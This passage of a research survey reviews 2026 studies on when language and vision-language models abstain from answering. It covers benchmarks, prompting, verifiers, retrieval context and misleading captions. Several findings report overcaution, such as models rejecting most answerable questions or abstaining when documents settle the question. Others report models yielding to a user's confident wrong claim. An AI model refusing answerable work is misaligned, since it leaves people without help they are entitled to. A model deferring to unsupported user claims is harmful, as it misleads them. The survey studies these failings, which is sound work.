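At 50%, the outside threshold scored clearly higher because it produced many more answers worth giving. If a right answer earns 1 point and an abstention earns 0.5, the outside threshold averaged 0.59 points per question, compared with 0.53 for the line and 0.74 for perfect selection. At 75%, the difference was too small to be sure of, and at 90%, both methods scored about the same as always abstaining.

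These results depend on having marked answers to similar questions. When Moon used TriviaQA answers to convert P(True) and applied the result to PopQA, the system answered 29% of the questions at the 75% threshold and scored below always abstaining, while the "I abstain" line scored slightly above always abstaining. From PopQA to TriviaQA, the system was too cautious but still beat the "I abstain" line at the 50% threshold. Changing the dataset preserved the ranking of the answers but moved the cut-off, because the same P(True) corresponded to a different chance of being right on each dataset.

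## Abstention in vision-language models

Withholding low-confidence answers doesn't work if a model stays confident when the evidence is removed, as vision-language models (VLMs) often do. In *How Murky Before a VLM Knows It Cannot See?*, Fauzan and Surya (2026) showed five small open VLMs a plain grey image with a red box on it and asked which of four objects was inside the box. Qwen3-VL-2B was right 26% of the time, about the rate expected by chance. Yet the average token probability of its chosen option was 82%, and its stated confidence was 90%.

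A photograph may not be enough to answer a question. The object may be absent, hidden behind something else, cut off by the frame, or too small or blurred to make out. The question may describe something that the picture contradicts, or the camera angle may make a fully visible object look larger or smaller than it is. In all of these cases, the model can still produce a plausible answer from the wording of the question and its own knowledge of what is usual. Fauzan and Surya cite DriveBench, a test of 12 VLMs on driving questions, in which the models often answered from general knowledge or hints in the text, especially when the image was degraded or missing.

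### Filtering out shortcuts

A test of visual abstention should require the model to look at the image. He and Chen (2026), in *From Knowing to Abstaining*, checked whether earlier benchmarks do. They trained small classifiers on the internal activity of Qwen2.5-VL-7B while it received only the question or only the image. On the MM-UPD benchmark, the question-only classifier separated answerable from unanswerable items with 90% accuracy. On the part of the TUBench benchmark that blanks out table cells to make questions unanswerable, the image-only classifier reached 99.7% accuracy. A model could do well on such items by recognising a style of question or an edited picture.

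He and Chen's own benchmark, VAD-R, uses unedited photographs. A large Qwen model wrote candidate questions, and 30,386 remained after a first check. He and Chen then ranked these by how badly a question-only classifier predicted whether they were answerable. They aimed to keep the hardest third, which left 8,357 questions, 4,066 of them supposedly unanswerable. Another model, Qwen3.6-27B, checked those 4,066 against the photographs, and only 926 passed. Adding an equal number of answerable questions brought the benchmark to 1,852, with 300 set aside for testing. On the test questions, the question-only and image-only classifiers were each right about 48% of the time, no better than chance. A human expert confirmed 93 of 100 sampled annotations.

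The relevant detail is too small or indistinct in about half of the unanswerable questions, and something hides it in 44% (a question can have both problems). One question is about the number on a blue billboard that is too far away and out of focus to read.

He and Chen tested 11 models in two ways. In direct answering, the prompt was just the question, with no mention of abstaining. In explicit judgement, the prompt asked whether a viewer could reliably answer the question from the image, yes or no. The table gives the results for eight models and the averages for all 11. The last column is calculated from the published share of answerable questions that each model accepted.

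| Model | Unanswerable, abstained when answering directly | Unanswerable, judged correctly when asked | Answerable, rejected when asked |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA 1.5 13B | 0% | 60% | 26% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 13% | 68% | 19% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 19% | 90% | 23% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 23% | 97% | 14% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 22% | 86% | 7% |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 12% | 89% | 10% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 15% | 99% | 62% |
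| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 23% | 97% | 23% |
| Average of eight open models | 11.4% | 78.0% | 22.8% |
| Average of three closed models | 16.3% | 94.9% | 31.6% |

The models almost never declined an answerable question when answering directly, so their better recognition of unanswerable questions came with more rejections of answerable ones. Claude Haiku 4.5 detected nearly all the unanswerable questions but also rejected 62% of the answerable ones, so a system that relied on its judgement would lose most of its good answers.

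Still, the explicit question made models better at telling unanswerable questions from answerable ones, as well as more cautious. When answering directly, Gemini 3.8 Flash declined 22.5% of the unanswerable questions and 2.6% of the answerable ones. This gives a d′, the measure of sensitivity from signal detection theory, of about 1.2. When it was asked to judge whether questions were answerable, its d′ was about 2.6. The estimate of 1.2 is rough, because the model declined only about four answerable questions, but a lower threshold for abstaining would not by itself have raised d′.

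Qwen3.6-27B's score of 97% may be inflated, because the same model had decided which unanswerable questions entered the benchmark and so was partly agreeing with its own earlier decisions.

Direct abstention also varied with the kind of question. No model abstained on more than 13% of the unanswerable counting questions. Qwen3.6-27B abstained on 13% of those but on 71% of the unanswerable questions about location. Perhaps a plausible number is easier to make up than a plausible location.

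### From an internal signal to a decision

He and Chen tested whether models detect missing evidence even when they answer. They examined the internal activity of Qwen2.5-VL-3B just before it replied, and took the difference between its average activity on answerable and unanswerable questions under the explicit-judgement prompt. They then measured how far its activity during direct answering lay along the same direction. In one late layer, this measure separated the two kinds of question with an AUROC of 0.90, close to the 0.92 for activity during explicit judgement. For the 7B model, the AUROC was 0.94.

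This is better evidence of an unused signal than probes on SelfAware or KUQ provide, because the wording of VAD-R's questions doesn't reveal which ones are answerable.

He and Chen suggest that the signal has little effect on the reply because training mostly rewards answers, although they don't test this. Their first remedy was to train the 3B model so that its internal score during direct answering matched its score during explicit judgement. This raised the share of correct decisions to answer or abstain from 76.7% with ordinary fine-tuning to 77.3%. The training changed the internal score but didn't directly change which word the model would write.

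Their second method, Rep2Act, makes the model write its decision first. The reply begins with a token for "answerable" or "unanswerable", followed by the reasoning and then the answer or an explanation of what is missing. The decision combines two probabilities:

P(answerable) = α × P_internal + (1 − α) × P_token

P_internal comes from a simple classifier on the model's later layers, and P_token comes from the model's scores for the two decision tokens. The weight α is 0.5 for the 3B model, so if the classifier gives 30% and the tokens give 60%, the combined figure is 45%. The model abstains because this is below 50%.

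Training adds two penalties to the usual ones. The first applies unless the correct decision token scores higher than the wrong one by a set margin. The second applies unless the correct reasoning and answer are more probable after the correct token than after the wrong one, which discourages the model from deciding to abstain and then answering. Either penalty alone raised the share of correct decisions from 73% to about 78%, and both together raised it to 86%.

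Training raised the share of correct decisions on the VAD-R test from 56.7% to 86.3% for the 3B model and from 59.3% to 88.7% for the 7B model. After training, the 3B model abstained on 86% of the unanswerable questions and answered 87% of the answerable ones. However, the untrained 7B model made 83.4% of decisions correctly when asked whether each question was answerable, so a prompt alone could have produced most of that model's improvement. Training lowered scores on three ordinary visual tests by at most 0.64 points.

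The method helped much less on other benchmarks. The 3B model's correct decisions rose from 53% to 57% on TUBench and from 51% to 55% on UNK-VQA, which contains altered images and questions. The AUROC of its decision score was 0.93 on VAD-R but only 0.57 and 0.58 on these two. Rep2Act may therefore have learned to detect the gaps typical of VAD-R, such as small or hidden details, rather than missing evidence in general. He and Chen emphasise that the 3B model narrowly beat GPT-4o on TUBench in F1, a score that combines precision and recall, but GPT-4o was slightly more accurate overall.

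Researchers can also use a model's internal signals without retraining it. In *Dr. No*, Hasanov, Renzulli and colleagues (2026) steered the older LLaVA 1.6 Mistral 7B with features from a sparse autoencoder, a network that breaks a model's activity down into many separate features, few of them active at once. They looked for features that were more active when the model correctly abstained, and for others that were more active when it answered correctly. While the model read the prompt, they strengthened the top three abstention features and weakened the top three answering features. A gate made the steering stronger when the abstention features were already active, to limit false abstentions.

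On UNK-VQA, steering balanced answering and abstaining better than confidence thresholds did. On MM-UPD, it worked best when the question didn't fit the image or the answer options didn't fit the question. When the options merely lacked the right answer, thresholds remained competitive. Hasanov and colleagues conclude that no single signal controls every kind of abstention. Part of steering's success on MM-UPD may not depend on the images, though. He and Chen found that the text alone was enough to identify 98% of the cases where the options didn't fit the question, but was no help in identifying questions that didn't fit the image. Steering's improvement on those questions is therefore better evidence of abstention based on the image.

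### Strong warnings and a second agent

Prompting alone can raise abstention in larger models too. Madhusudhan, Yadav and Lacoste (2026), whose paper has the same title as Kamiński and colleagues' *Knowing When Not to Answer*, built the MM-AQA benchmark by making answerable questions unanswerable. One part has 553 questions from MMMU, a set of university-level problems with images, and 253 of them are unanswerable. The changes include covering most of an image with black rectangles, blurring it, and rewriting the question to ask for something the image can't show.

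The standard prompt did not mention abstaining. A strong abstention clause warned that wrong answers could have extreme consequences, including prison for the user, and told the model to say "I Don't Know" if unsure. In a third arrangement, a second copy of the model checked each answer given under the standard prompt and either approved it or replaced it with an abstention. This verifier's instructions stated that approving a wrong answer was worse than abstaining.

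The last column of the table is calculated from the published rates.

| Model and arrangement | Abstention rate | Unanswerable, abstained | Answerable, right | Answerable, declined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, standard | 0.5% | 1% | 61% | 0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, strong clause | 21.6% | 42% | 60% | 5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, verifier | 65.0% | 83% | 38% | 50% |
| GPT-5, standard | 3.0% | 5% | 68% | 1% |
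| GPT-5, strong clause | 23.0% | 37% | 62% | 11% |
| GPT-5, verifier | 40.1% | 62% | 54% | 22% |
| Qwen 2.5 32B, standard | 2.2% | 4% | 50% | 1% |
| Qwen 2.5 32B, strong clause | 9.4% | 18% | 47% | 2% |
| Qwen 2.5 32B, verifier | 41.2% | 56% | 36% | 29% |

Madhusudhan and colleagues found abstentions by searching for set phrases, so the true rates may be somewhat higher, but the clause clearly had a large effect. It also affected the two leading models differently. They abstained at similar rates, but about 88% of Sonnet's abstentions were on unanswerable questions, compared with 74% of GPT-5's.

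GPT-5's additional abstentions on answerable questions prevented few mistakes. Under the strong clause, it declined about 10 percentage points more of these questions and got 6.5 points fewer right. If its other answers stayed the same, it would have answered about two-thirds of the newly declined questions correctly, which is close to its usual accuracy. The verifier did no better for GPT-5. With the clause, Sonnet declined about five points more but got only one point fewer right, so the questions it newly declined seem to be mostly ones it would have got wrong. That estimate rests on about 14 questions.

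The verifier greatly increased correct abstentions, but it also removed more than a third of Sonnet's right answers. Compared with the strong clause, Sonnet's verifier handled 41 percentage points more of the unanswerable questions correctly and about 21 points fewer of the answerable ones. If all errors count equally, the verifier is better for Sonnet only when more than about a third of the questions are unanswerable, and for GPT-5 only when more than about a quarter are. Close to half of MM-AQA is unanswerable, which favours the verifier, but the share is probably much smaller in many real uses. Letting the two agents discuss an answer for up to three rounds did not reliably help.

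An alternative that needs only a single reply did surprisingly well. In one test, the prompt told Sonnet to consider what evidence was present and what was missing before deciding whether to answer. Sonnet got 64% of the answerable MMMU questions right and abstained on 63% of the unanswerable ones. This matches the VAD-R result that models detect insufficient evidence much better when a prompt asks about it. The benefit did not carry over fully to long documents, where the same instruction raised correct abstentions to 83% but lowered right answers from 67% under the standard prompt to 46%.

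### Evidence that fades gradually

Fauzan and Surya tested what happens when evidence disappears by degrees. They took 1,000 photographs, estimated how far away everything in them was, and added artificial fog. The share of an object's light that reaches the camera through the fog is

t = exp(−3.912 × z / V)

where z is the object's distance and V is the visibility, the distance at which t falls to 2%. At a visibility of 7.8 metres, about 8% of the light from an object 5 metres away gets through. The metres are approximate, since the distances are themselves estimates.

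The models had to identify the object in a red box from four options. In separate runs, the researchers added a fifth option to abstain, worded either as "I cannot tell, the image is too unclear to decide" or as "I don't know". These are the results for Qwen3-VL-2B:

| Visibility | Accuracy | Token-probability confidence | Verbal confidence | Chose "too unclear" | Chose "I don't know" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
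| No fog | 99% | 100% | 95% | 1% | 0% |
| 62.5 m | 97% | 99% | 95% | 8% | 1% |
| 15.6 m | 74% | 91% | 93% | 44% | 19% |
| 7.8 m | 38% | 82% | 90% | 85% | 53% |
| 1.95 m | 25% | 81% | 90% | 93% | 64% |

In four of the five models, token-probability confidence was still between 68% and 84% in the thickest fog, where accuracy was at or near chance. Asking the models to give a low number if the image was too unclear did not change this pattern. With that request, Qwen3-VL-2B's verbal confidence at 1.95 metres was 96%. The fifth model, SmolVLM2, was underconfident in clear conditions, but its confidence fell along with its accuracy.

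These figures apply only when the model must choose between four objects. The same model that gave its top choice a probability of 81% in thick fog chose "too unclear" 93% of the time when that option was available. High confidence among the available answers therefore doesn't mean that a model would answer if it could abstain. Adding a "too unclear" option would stop most of these guesses, many of which would pass a confidence threshold.

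Naming the reason helped Qwen3-VL-2B most and InternVL3.5-2B somewhat, but made little difference to Gemma 4 E2B. It also wasn't better than "I don't know" at every level of fog. At 15.6 metres, Qwen3-VL-2B was wrong 26% of the time when it had to answer, but chose "too unclear" on 44% of the questions. Its 19% rate for "I don't know" was closer to its error rate.

SmolVLM2 chose "too unclear" for 96% of the photographs without fog, although it could identify 85% of the objects when it had to answer. It also chose "too unclear" for every photograph in thick fog, so one could tell almost nothing from its abstentions about whether it could see the object. When the option was "I don't know" instead, it abstained on 48% of the clear photographs and all of the foggiest ones, which is still too cautious but far more informative.

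On yes/no questions, such as whether the object in the box was a car, the four confident models almost never used the option to abstain. In the thickest fog they answered "No" almost every time, whether or not the named object was there. "No" can also mean that no car is visible, so a model can answer a yes/no question without evidence and still sound reasonable.

### Hidden objects and misleading angles

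In *Seeing Isn't Knowing*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) used computer-generated rooms, which let them change what the camera could see without changing the room. In one part of the test, they placed furniture in front of an object and asked about the object's position, depth or size. When less than 5% of the object was visible, the correct answer was "Cannot determine", which was always one of the options.

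They report recall, the measure used in AbstentionBench, and precision, the share of a model's abstentions that were on unanswerable questions. Unanswerable questions made up 22% of the set, so a model that abstained at random would have a precision of about 22%. An asterisk marks figures calculated from the published ones.

| Model | Precision | Recall | Abstention rate* | Answerable, declined* |
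|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 42% | 64% | 33% | 25% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 51% | 49% | 21% | 14% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 45% | 42% | 20% | 14% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-32B | 50% | 46% | 20% | 13% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 62% | 51% | 18% | 9% |
| GPT-5.4 | 53% | 21% | 9% | 5% |
| InternVL3-8B | 54% | 8% | 3% | 2% |
| GPT-5 mini | 63% | 8% | 3% | 1% |

All eight models did better than abstaining at random, but none had both high precision and high recall. GPT-4o caught the most unanswerable questions, largely because it abstained often. Gemini 3 Flash abstained slightly less often than Qwen2.5-VL-7B but caught more unanswerable questions and made fewer false abstentions.

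The second part concerned misleading angles. The camera was closer to one of two similar objects, so that two chairs of equal size looked different or the smaller of two paintings looked larger. The researchers asked which object was physically larger. GPT-4o was no more likely to abstain on misleading views than on clear ones. Misleading views made up 47% of the set and 47% of its abstentions, so it must have abstained on about 38% of each kind. Most of the other models rarely abstained and usually chose the object that looked larger. Gemini 3 Flash chose it on 68% of the misleading views and abstained on 6%. Zhang and colleagues point out that abstaining isn't always correct here, because perspective cues can sometimes reveal the true sizes.

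GPT-5.4 picked the informative view from five candidates 71% of the time. In a combined task, it succeeded if it gave the physically correct answer straight away, or if it first abstained and then picked the informative view. It succeeded on only 28.5% of the questions, with correct answers contributing 15.6 percentage points. After abstaining, it chose the right view about three times in four, but it abstained on just 16.7% of the questions, so the weak step was recognising that it needed another view.

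Prompting GPT-5 mini to check the evidence and the viewpoint first raised its recall on hidden objects from 8% to 30%, but lowered its accuracy on answerable questions from 66% to 55%. After fine-tuning, Qwen2.5-VL-7B never followed the misleading appearance. It abstained on 86% of the misleading views and gave the physically correct answer on the other 14%, though these percentages appear to be based on only 29 questions and so are imprecise. Showing Gemini 2.5 Flash a second view of the same objects raised its share of correct answers from 25% to 51%, while a depth map raised it only to 33%.

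### Shared causes and visual ones

Much of this is also true of text models, which tend to answer despite an internal signal that a question is unanswerable, and whose abstention rates depend heavily on the prompt. None of these visual studies tested the largest models of late 2026, so they can't show whether the wide differences on AA-Omniscience also appear with images.

Misleading angles are a different problem, because the model may not contain the missing information. Zhang and colleagues trained probes on Qwen2.5-VL-7B to predict which object looked larger and which really was larger. The probes easily predicted apparent size from the model's activity, but their predictions of real size were close to chance. A method like Rep2Act, which makes better use of an existing signal, would have little signal to use here, whereas a second photograph adds information that the first one lacks.

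Models can also fail to notice that an image lacks the information they need. With the strong clause and step-by-step reasoning, Claude Sonnet 4.5 abstained on 79% of the MMMU questions that Madhusudhan and colleagues had rewritten to ask for something the image couldn't show. It abstained on only 26% when they left the question intact and removed or covered much of the image. They suggest that a sensible question makes the model more likely to reconstruct an answer from what remains of the image.

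Their long-document questions, which use page images containing text, tables and charts, were easier in this respect. Sonnet abstained on 86% of those with the relevant evidence removed, but far less often when the researchers added a contradictory caption. Its verbal confidence was also more useful on documents. When the researchers counted every answer with a confidence of 4 out of 5 or lower as an abstention, the abstention rate was 45.2% on both sets. Those abstentions covered 77% of the unanswerable document questions and about 19% of the answerable ones, compared with 59% and about 34% for the MMMU questions.

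## How added context changes abstention and its link to accuracy

In retrieval-augmented generation, a system searches for relevant passages and adds them to the prompt before the model answers. If the question is who sang "I'm Gonna Run Away from You", a passage can name Tami Lynn, who is the right answer, give related information without naming her, or name the wrong singer. A conversation can also add someone's opinion.

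| Added text | Example | What a good abstainer does |
|---|---|---|
| Settles the question | An article that names Tami Lynn as the singer | Answers |
| Relevant but insufficient | A history of the song that leaves out the singer | Abstains, unless it knows the singer and may answer from memory |
| Irrelevant | A cricket report | Answers or abstains as it would have without the text |
| Misleading | An article that names Anne Archer | Relies on better evidence if it has any, and abstains if it can't tell which source is right |
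| Conversational | A user who insists it was Anne Archer | Gives the claim little weight, since it comes with no evidence |

### Sufficient context

*Sufficient Context* (Joren, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) defines a context as sufficient if it supports a plausible answer to the question. "Ali lives in Paris" isn't sufficient to say which country Ali lives in, because there is also a Paris in Texas. It becomes sufficient if the text adds that Ali took a train from Paris to Marseille. The answer doesn't have to be true, so an article that names the wrong singer is still sufficient when the question is who sang a song. A system can therefore apply the definition without knowing the right answer.

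Gemini 1.5 Pro applied the definition of sufficient context correctly to 93% of 115 difficult examples. It judged the context insufficient for 55% of a sample of MuSiQue questions, even though all of them were labelled answerable.

Retrieval raised the share of correct answers but lowered abstention. Claude 3.5 Sonnet abstained on 84% of questions without retrieved passages and 52% with them. Gemini 1.5 Pro's rate fell from 100% to 19%, and GPT-4o's from 34% to 31%. These rates include questions that the passages answered, so some of the decrease was appropriate. But when the passages were insufficient, the models still gave many wrong answers instead of abstaining. In these cases, Claude abstained more than Gemini and GPT-4o but also gave fewer correct answers. Gemma 2 27B generally gave wrong answers most often.

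Always abstaining when the context is insufficient would be too strict, because the leading models got 35% to 62% of such questions right. Some of these were lucky guesses on yes/no questions. In other cases the model filled in a missing fact from memory, such as which television role an actress had played when the passages only listed her as part of a film's cast. Joren and colleagues therefore used both the sufficiency label and the model's own confidence to decide when to abstain. Compared with using confidence alone, this improved Gemma's accuracy on the HotpotQA questions it answered by more than 10% when it answered the fewest questions, but made no difference on MuSiQue.

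### Irrelevant and nearly relevant passages

Models recognise insufficient passages more easily when the passages are plainly about something else. Franzone, Noël and colleagues (2026), in *Building Legal Reward Models for Grounding and Abstention*, gave four open models 100 questions on criminal law in the Australian state of Victoria. For each question they removed the passage with the answer, along with everything else on its topic, and supplied ten other passages. The models correctly abstained 95% of the time when the ten passages were chosen at random, and 74% of the time when a keyword search picked them for their similarity to the question.

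Similar passages mainly made the models worse at distinguishing contexts that contained the evidence from those that didn't, rather than just readier to answer. They led to more answers when the right passage was missing but slightly fewer when it was present. When the researchers kept the right passage and added nine others, the models attempted 78.5% of the questions with random additions and 75% with additions from the keyword search. If every unattempted question counts as an abstention, sensitivity (d′) falls from about 2.4 with random passages to 1.3 with similar ones.

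### Misleading passages

Setiawan (2026), in *Prompt-Based Abstention Fails Under Misleading Context*, compared missing evidence with false evidence on the same questions. The study, from August 2026, used three small models and two sets of questions, Natural Questions (NQ) and HotpotQA. Each prompt had five passages:

- **Supportive:** all five slots held passages that support the answer.
- **Degraded:** three slots held supporting passages and two held similar passages without the answer.
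- **Missing:** all five passages were similar but lacked the answer.
- **Misleading:** one passage had a wrong answer in place of the right one, such as Anne Archer for Tami Lynn, and the other four lacked the answer.

The table shows how often the models answered when the evidence was missing or misleading. In one version, the prompt included an instruction to abstain if the passages didn't contain enough information.

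| Model and questions | Missing, no instruction | Misleading, no instruction | Missing, told to abstain | Misleading, told to abstain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-4-mini, NQ | 27% | 82% | 1% | 43% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, NQ | 3% | 83% | 0% | 74% |
| Qwen2.5 7B, NQ | 0% | 79% | 0% | 71% |
| Phi-4-mini, HotpotQA | 3% | 31% | 0% | 14% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, HotpotQA | 4% | 47% | 1% | 28% |
| Qwen2.5 7B, HotpotQA | 1% | 28% | 0% | 19% |

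With the instruction, the models almost never answered when the evidence was missing, but they answered 42% of the misleading questions on average. Of those answers, 63% repeated the planted error and only 3% were right. The models answered 79% of the questions with either supportive or degraded passages. With degraded passages, they declined to answer 9% of the questions they had answered correctly with supportive ones. Asking them to reason about the evidence first lowered the answer rate on misleading questions only to 38% and raised these false abstentions to 11.5%.

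Setiawan suggests that HotpotQA's rates are lower because its questions take multiple steps, so a changed name can break the link between two facts and make the error easier to notice.

Whether the models should have abstained on all the misleading questions is debatable. The false passage is sufficient by Joren and colleagues' definition, and the prompt told the models to use only the passages, so a model that replied "Anne Archer" was following instructions. The models also got only 12% of these questions right from memory, so they had little else to rely on. The experiment shows that checking whether a passage is sufficient doesn't detect whether it is false, which is a limit of the instruction as much as of the models.

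Setiawan also tried comparing each answer with one that the same model gave without any passages. The system abstained if the two disagreed and the model was at least 50% confident in its answer from memory. This cut the answer rate on misleading questions to 13%, but it discarded half of the models' correct answers even when the passages were supportive. The comparison added abstentions on about 24% of all misleading questions. Because the models could answer only 12% correctly from memory, at least about half of these extra abstentions must have come from cases where the answer from memory and the passage were both wrong.

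### Misleading captions

When an image shows the answer but the caption is misleading, the model should ignore the caption and answer from the image. Zhao, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *On Robustness and Chain-of-Thought consistency of RL-Finetuned VLMs*, tested five open vision-language models on questions about counting and spatial relations, and found that adding captions that pointed to a wrong option substantially reduced accuracy.

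The researchers then added an "I'm not sure" option to see whether the models were merely uncertain. These are the average abstention rates:

| Model | No caption | Misleading caption | Misleading caption with a disclaimer |
|---|---|---|---|
| SpaceR | 6.3% | 6.7% | 12.3% |
| Video-R1 | 5.4% | 8.0% | 8.4% |
| Vision-R1 | 0.6% | 0.3% | 0.4% |
| VLAA-Thinker | 4.7% | 5.3% | 3.8% |
| ViGoRL-Spatial | 8.1% | 9.9% | 12.3% |

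The caption barely changed how often the models abstained, and the new option didn't restore their accuracy. In a separate measurement without that option, the caption lowered the probability of the right answer. So the caption seems to have misled the models more than it made them unsure. Adding a disclaimer to the caption, such as "but I could be wrong", restored much of the lost probability.

Misleading captions had less effect on closed models, including o3 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. These models often detected the conflict between caption and image but sometimes explained it away, for example by treating a cooler in the image as the "bucket" in the caption.

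### When abstaining is right and when it is a failure

The same abstention can be right or wrong depending on which documents the model has. *Beyond Case Law* (Chae, Yeom and colleagues, 2026) tested five models on 3,395 multiple-choice questions about South Korean fire-safety law, each of which needs two linked documents. For example, one decree classes a storey as windowless if its openings cover no more than 1/30 of its floor area, but a different decree defines floor area. The models received neither document, both, or only the first. One of the answer options was that the available information didn't settle the question.

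| Model | No documents: right / wrong / abstained | Both documents: right / wrong / abstained | One missing: correctly abstained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exaone 3.5 7.8B | 58% / 26% / 16% | 82% / 10% / 8% | 52% |
| HyperClovaX 14B | 65% / 30% / 4% | 84% / 10% / 5% | 43% |
| Qwen3 8B | 56% / 37% / 7% | 79% / 15% / 6% | 51% |
| Qwen3 32B | 61% / 27% / 13% | 86% / 9% / 4% | 54% |
| GPT-4o | 67% / 19% / 15% | 85% / 1% / 13% | 72% |

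Without documents, abstentions seem to mostly replace wrong answers. GPT-4o and HyperClovaX answered nearly the same share of questions correctly, but GPT-4o's share of abstentions was about 11 percentage points higher and its share of wrong answers was 12 points lower.

With both documents, the evidence settles the question, so every abstention is a failure to use it. GPT-4o still abstained on 13% of questions, almost the same rate as without documents, and Chae and colleagues consider this overcautious. Whether it is a bad policy depends on how heavily wrong answers are penalized. Compared with Qwen3 32B, GPT-4o gave 0.8 percentage points fewer right answers but 8.2 percentage points fewer wrong ones. GPT-4o therefore scores higher if a wrong answer loses more than about a tenth of what a right one earns. However, GPT-4o may have had an advantage because the researchers used it to write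 the questions.

When one document is missing, the correct reply is to abstain, and GPT-4o scored highest. This mostly reflects a greater overall tendency to abstain, since it also abstained more when nothing was missing. On these figures, its d′, which measures how well a model distinguishes the two cases, is about 1.7, compared with 1.8 for Qwen3 32B.

The marking also counts an answer from memory as a mistake, even when it is legally correct. The prompt told the models to rely only on the documents, so this is a fair test of whether they followed the instruction. But the models got 56% to 67% of the questions right with no documents, so many of the answers marked wrong when one document was missing may have been correct. Further training on legal texts made two Qwen3 models more accurate with no documents or with both, but less likely to abstain when one was missing. Chae and colleagues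 attribute the drop in abstention to overconfidence, but the models may also have learned some of the missing provisions.

Only the prompts with documents included an instruction to abstain if the documents didn't contain the answer. Comparing one document with both therefore shows the effect of added context more clearly than comparing either condition with no documents.

### Testing whether the answer follows the text

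If a model should rely only on the documents, a developer needs a way to detect answers from memory. In *Twin Worlds*, Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026) replace the names in both the question and the passages with invented ones, then ask the model again. An answer taken from the text should change to match the new names, but an answer from memory probably won't, because the model knows nothing about the invented person.

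One question was which position the footballer Gareth Bale played in his final season. The passage mentions only that he spent much of his career as a winger. Given his real name, the model answered "winger". Given each of three invented names in turn, it answered "winger" once and replied twice that there was no information. The agreement score was therefore 1/3, below the threshold of 0.6, so the system abstained.

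Familiar names seem to prompt remembered answers. When the passages mentioned the right people and places but didn't support an answer, GPT-5.1's answers still matched 47.5% of the time after the names were replaced with other real names, but only 21.5% of the time with invented names. This fits the evidence from inside the network that signals of familiarity help switch off abstention.

Nguyen and colleagues chose 200 difficult unanswerable questions because two checks favoured answering them. One check looks for agreement between repeated answers, and the other is Joren and colleagues' sufficiency check. The name-swapping method abstained on 71% of these questions, compared with 9% for the agreement check and 11% for the sufficiency check. Those two low rates are largely a result of how the questions were chosen. A fairer comparison is with methods that played no part in the choice, which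 abstained on 18% to 31%, still far below 71%. On two sets of mostly answerable questions, the name-swapping method abstained on less than 3%, so its success doesn't come from declining everything.

Comparing the system's answers from the original article and from a copy with invented names should be much less useful when the article contains a planted error. If the article clearly names the wrong singer, the copy will clearly give that singer's invented name. The two answers will then agree, and the system will give the false one.

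### Earlier answers and insistent users

The conversation can change how often a model abstains even when the passages stay the same. In *Can Search Agents Correct Their Own Errors?*, Pagadala, Rao and Ganguly (2026) started from difficult questions that each model had answered wrongly without evidence. They put the wrong answer back into the conversation, either as an earlier reply by the assistant or as a claim by the user, and varied the passages. The table shows abstention rates averaged over the different ways of presenting the wrong answer. Every column except the first also includes cases where the wrong answer was not presented.

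| Model | No passages | Passages without the answer | Partial evidence | Passages with the answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 31B | 8.5% | 57.8% | 42.6% | 1.3% |
| Qwen3.5 35B | 2.0% | 41.8% | 27.9% | 1.3% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 29.0% | 31.9% | 21.2% | 2.4% |
| Nemotron 3 Nano 30B | 1.5% | 0.6% | 0.2% | 0.0% |

Adding passages that lacked the answer made Gemma and Qwen abstain far more often, unlike the models in Joren and colleagues' study. Part of the difference comes from how the questions were selected, since every model had already answered them once instead of abstaining. Three of the models still, sensibly, abstained less as the evidence became more complete, but Nemotron answered almost every question regardless of the evidence.

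When the passages lacked the answer, adding an earlier reply that confidently gave a wrong one ("The answer is…") lowered Gemma's abstention rate by 31.9 percentage points and that of gpt-oss by 6.7. Gemma had abstained on 383 questions without the earlier reply. With it, Gemma still abstained on 190 of these, repeated the supplied wrong answer on 160, gave another wrong answer on 31, and answered none correctly. The other two responses failed.

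When the user was "certain" and asked for confirmation, the effect on some models was the opposite. Abstention rose by 41.3 points for gpt-oss and 21.1 for Qwen, and hardly changed for Gemma. Pagadala and colleagues point out that a model may reply that it can't confirm the claim, which they count as an abstention. The researchers changed both the speaker and the wording, so it isn't clear which change mattered.

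User insistence lowered accuracy even when the passages contained the answer. The accuracy of gpt-oss fell from 94.9% to 82.4%. Of the questions it had answered correctly without the user's claim, it now abstained on 34 and accepted the claim on 19. Nemotron's accuracy fell from 73.2% to 40.3%, mostly because it agreed with the user. Accuracy alone does not show whether a model abstained or accepted the user's claim.

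### Requests for advice

The purpose of a question can also make models less cautious. In *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution*, Okumura (2026) gave four models data that linked the use of AI tools to better business results but didn't show that the tools caused them. One prompt asked for an academic analysis of cause and effect, and the other for management advice. Okumura counted a reply as cautious if it named a specific alternative explanation, such as other changes made at the same time.

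| Model | Academic analysis | Management advice | Advice after a follow-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 100% | 17% | 93% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 100% | 18% | 98% |
| GPT 5.5 | 100% | 17% | 100% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 92% | 7% | 73% |

The follow-up only asked the models to reconsider "from the perspective of causal relationships", so its success is good evidence that they could recognise the problem but hadn't mentioned it. The effect of the management setting itself is less certain, because the academic prompt explicitly asked about causal relationships and the management prompt didn't.

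A comparison within the management prompts avoids that problem. In one scenario the user asked how to judge whether to adopt AI, and 34 of 40 replies were cautious. In the other five the user asked for a plan or for arguments to present, and 1 of 200 replies was cautious. Because only one scenario used the more open question, that scenario's content could also explain the difference. Okumura measured caution about causes rather than replies of "I don't know", so the results are only indirect evidence about abstention.

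### Why added text changes abstention

Joren and colleagues suggest that any added text may make a model more confident, but they didn't test this. Added text could also lower the model's confidence threshold for answering, or signal that the user expects an answer. The last two explanations overlap, since a signal that the user expects an answer may itself lower the threshold.

Setiawan's results are hard to explain by a lower threshold alone. The missing and misleading prompts had the same number of passages and the same instruction, so both should have signalled equally strongly that an answer was expected. Yet the models answered at most 1% of the questions with the missing prompts and 14% to 74% with the misleading ones, probably because the false passage made them confident in a particular answer. The captions similarly moved the vision-language models' probability to a wrong option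 without changing abstention much.

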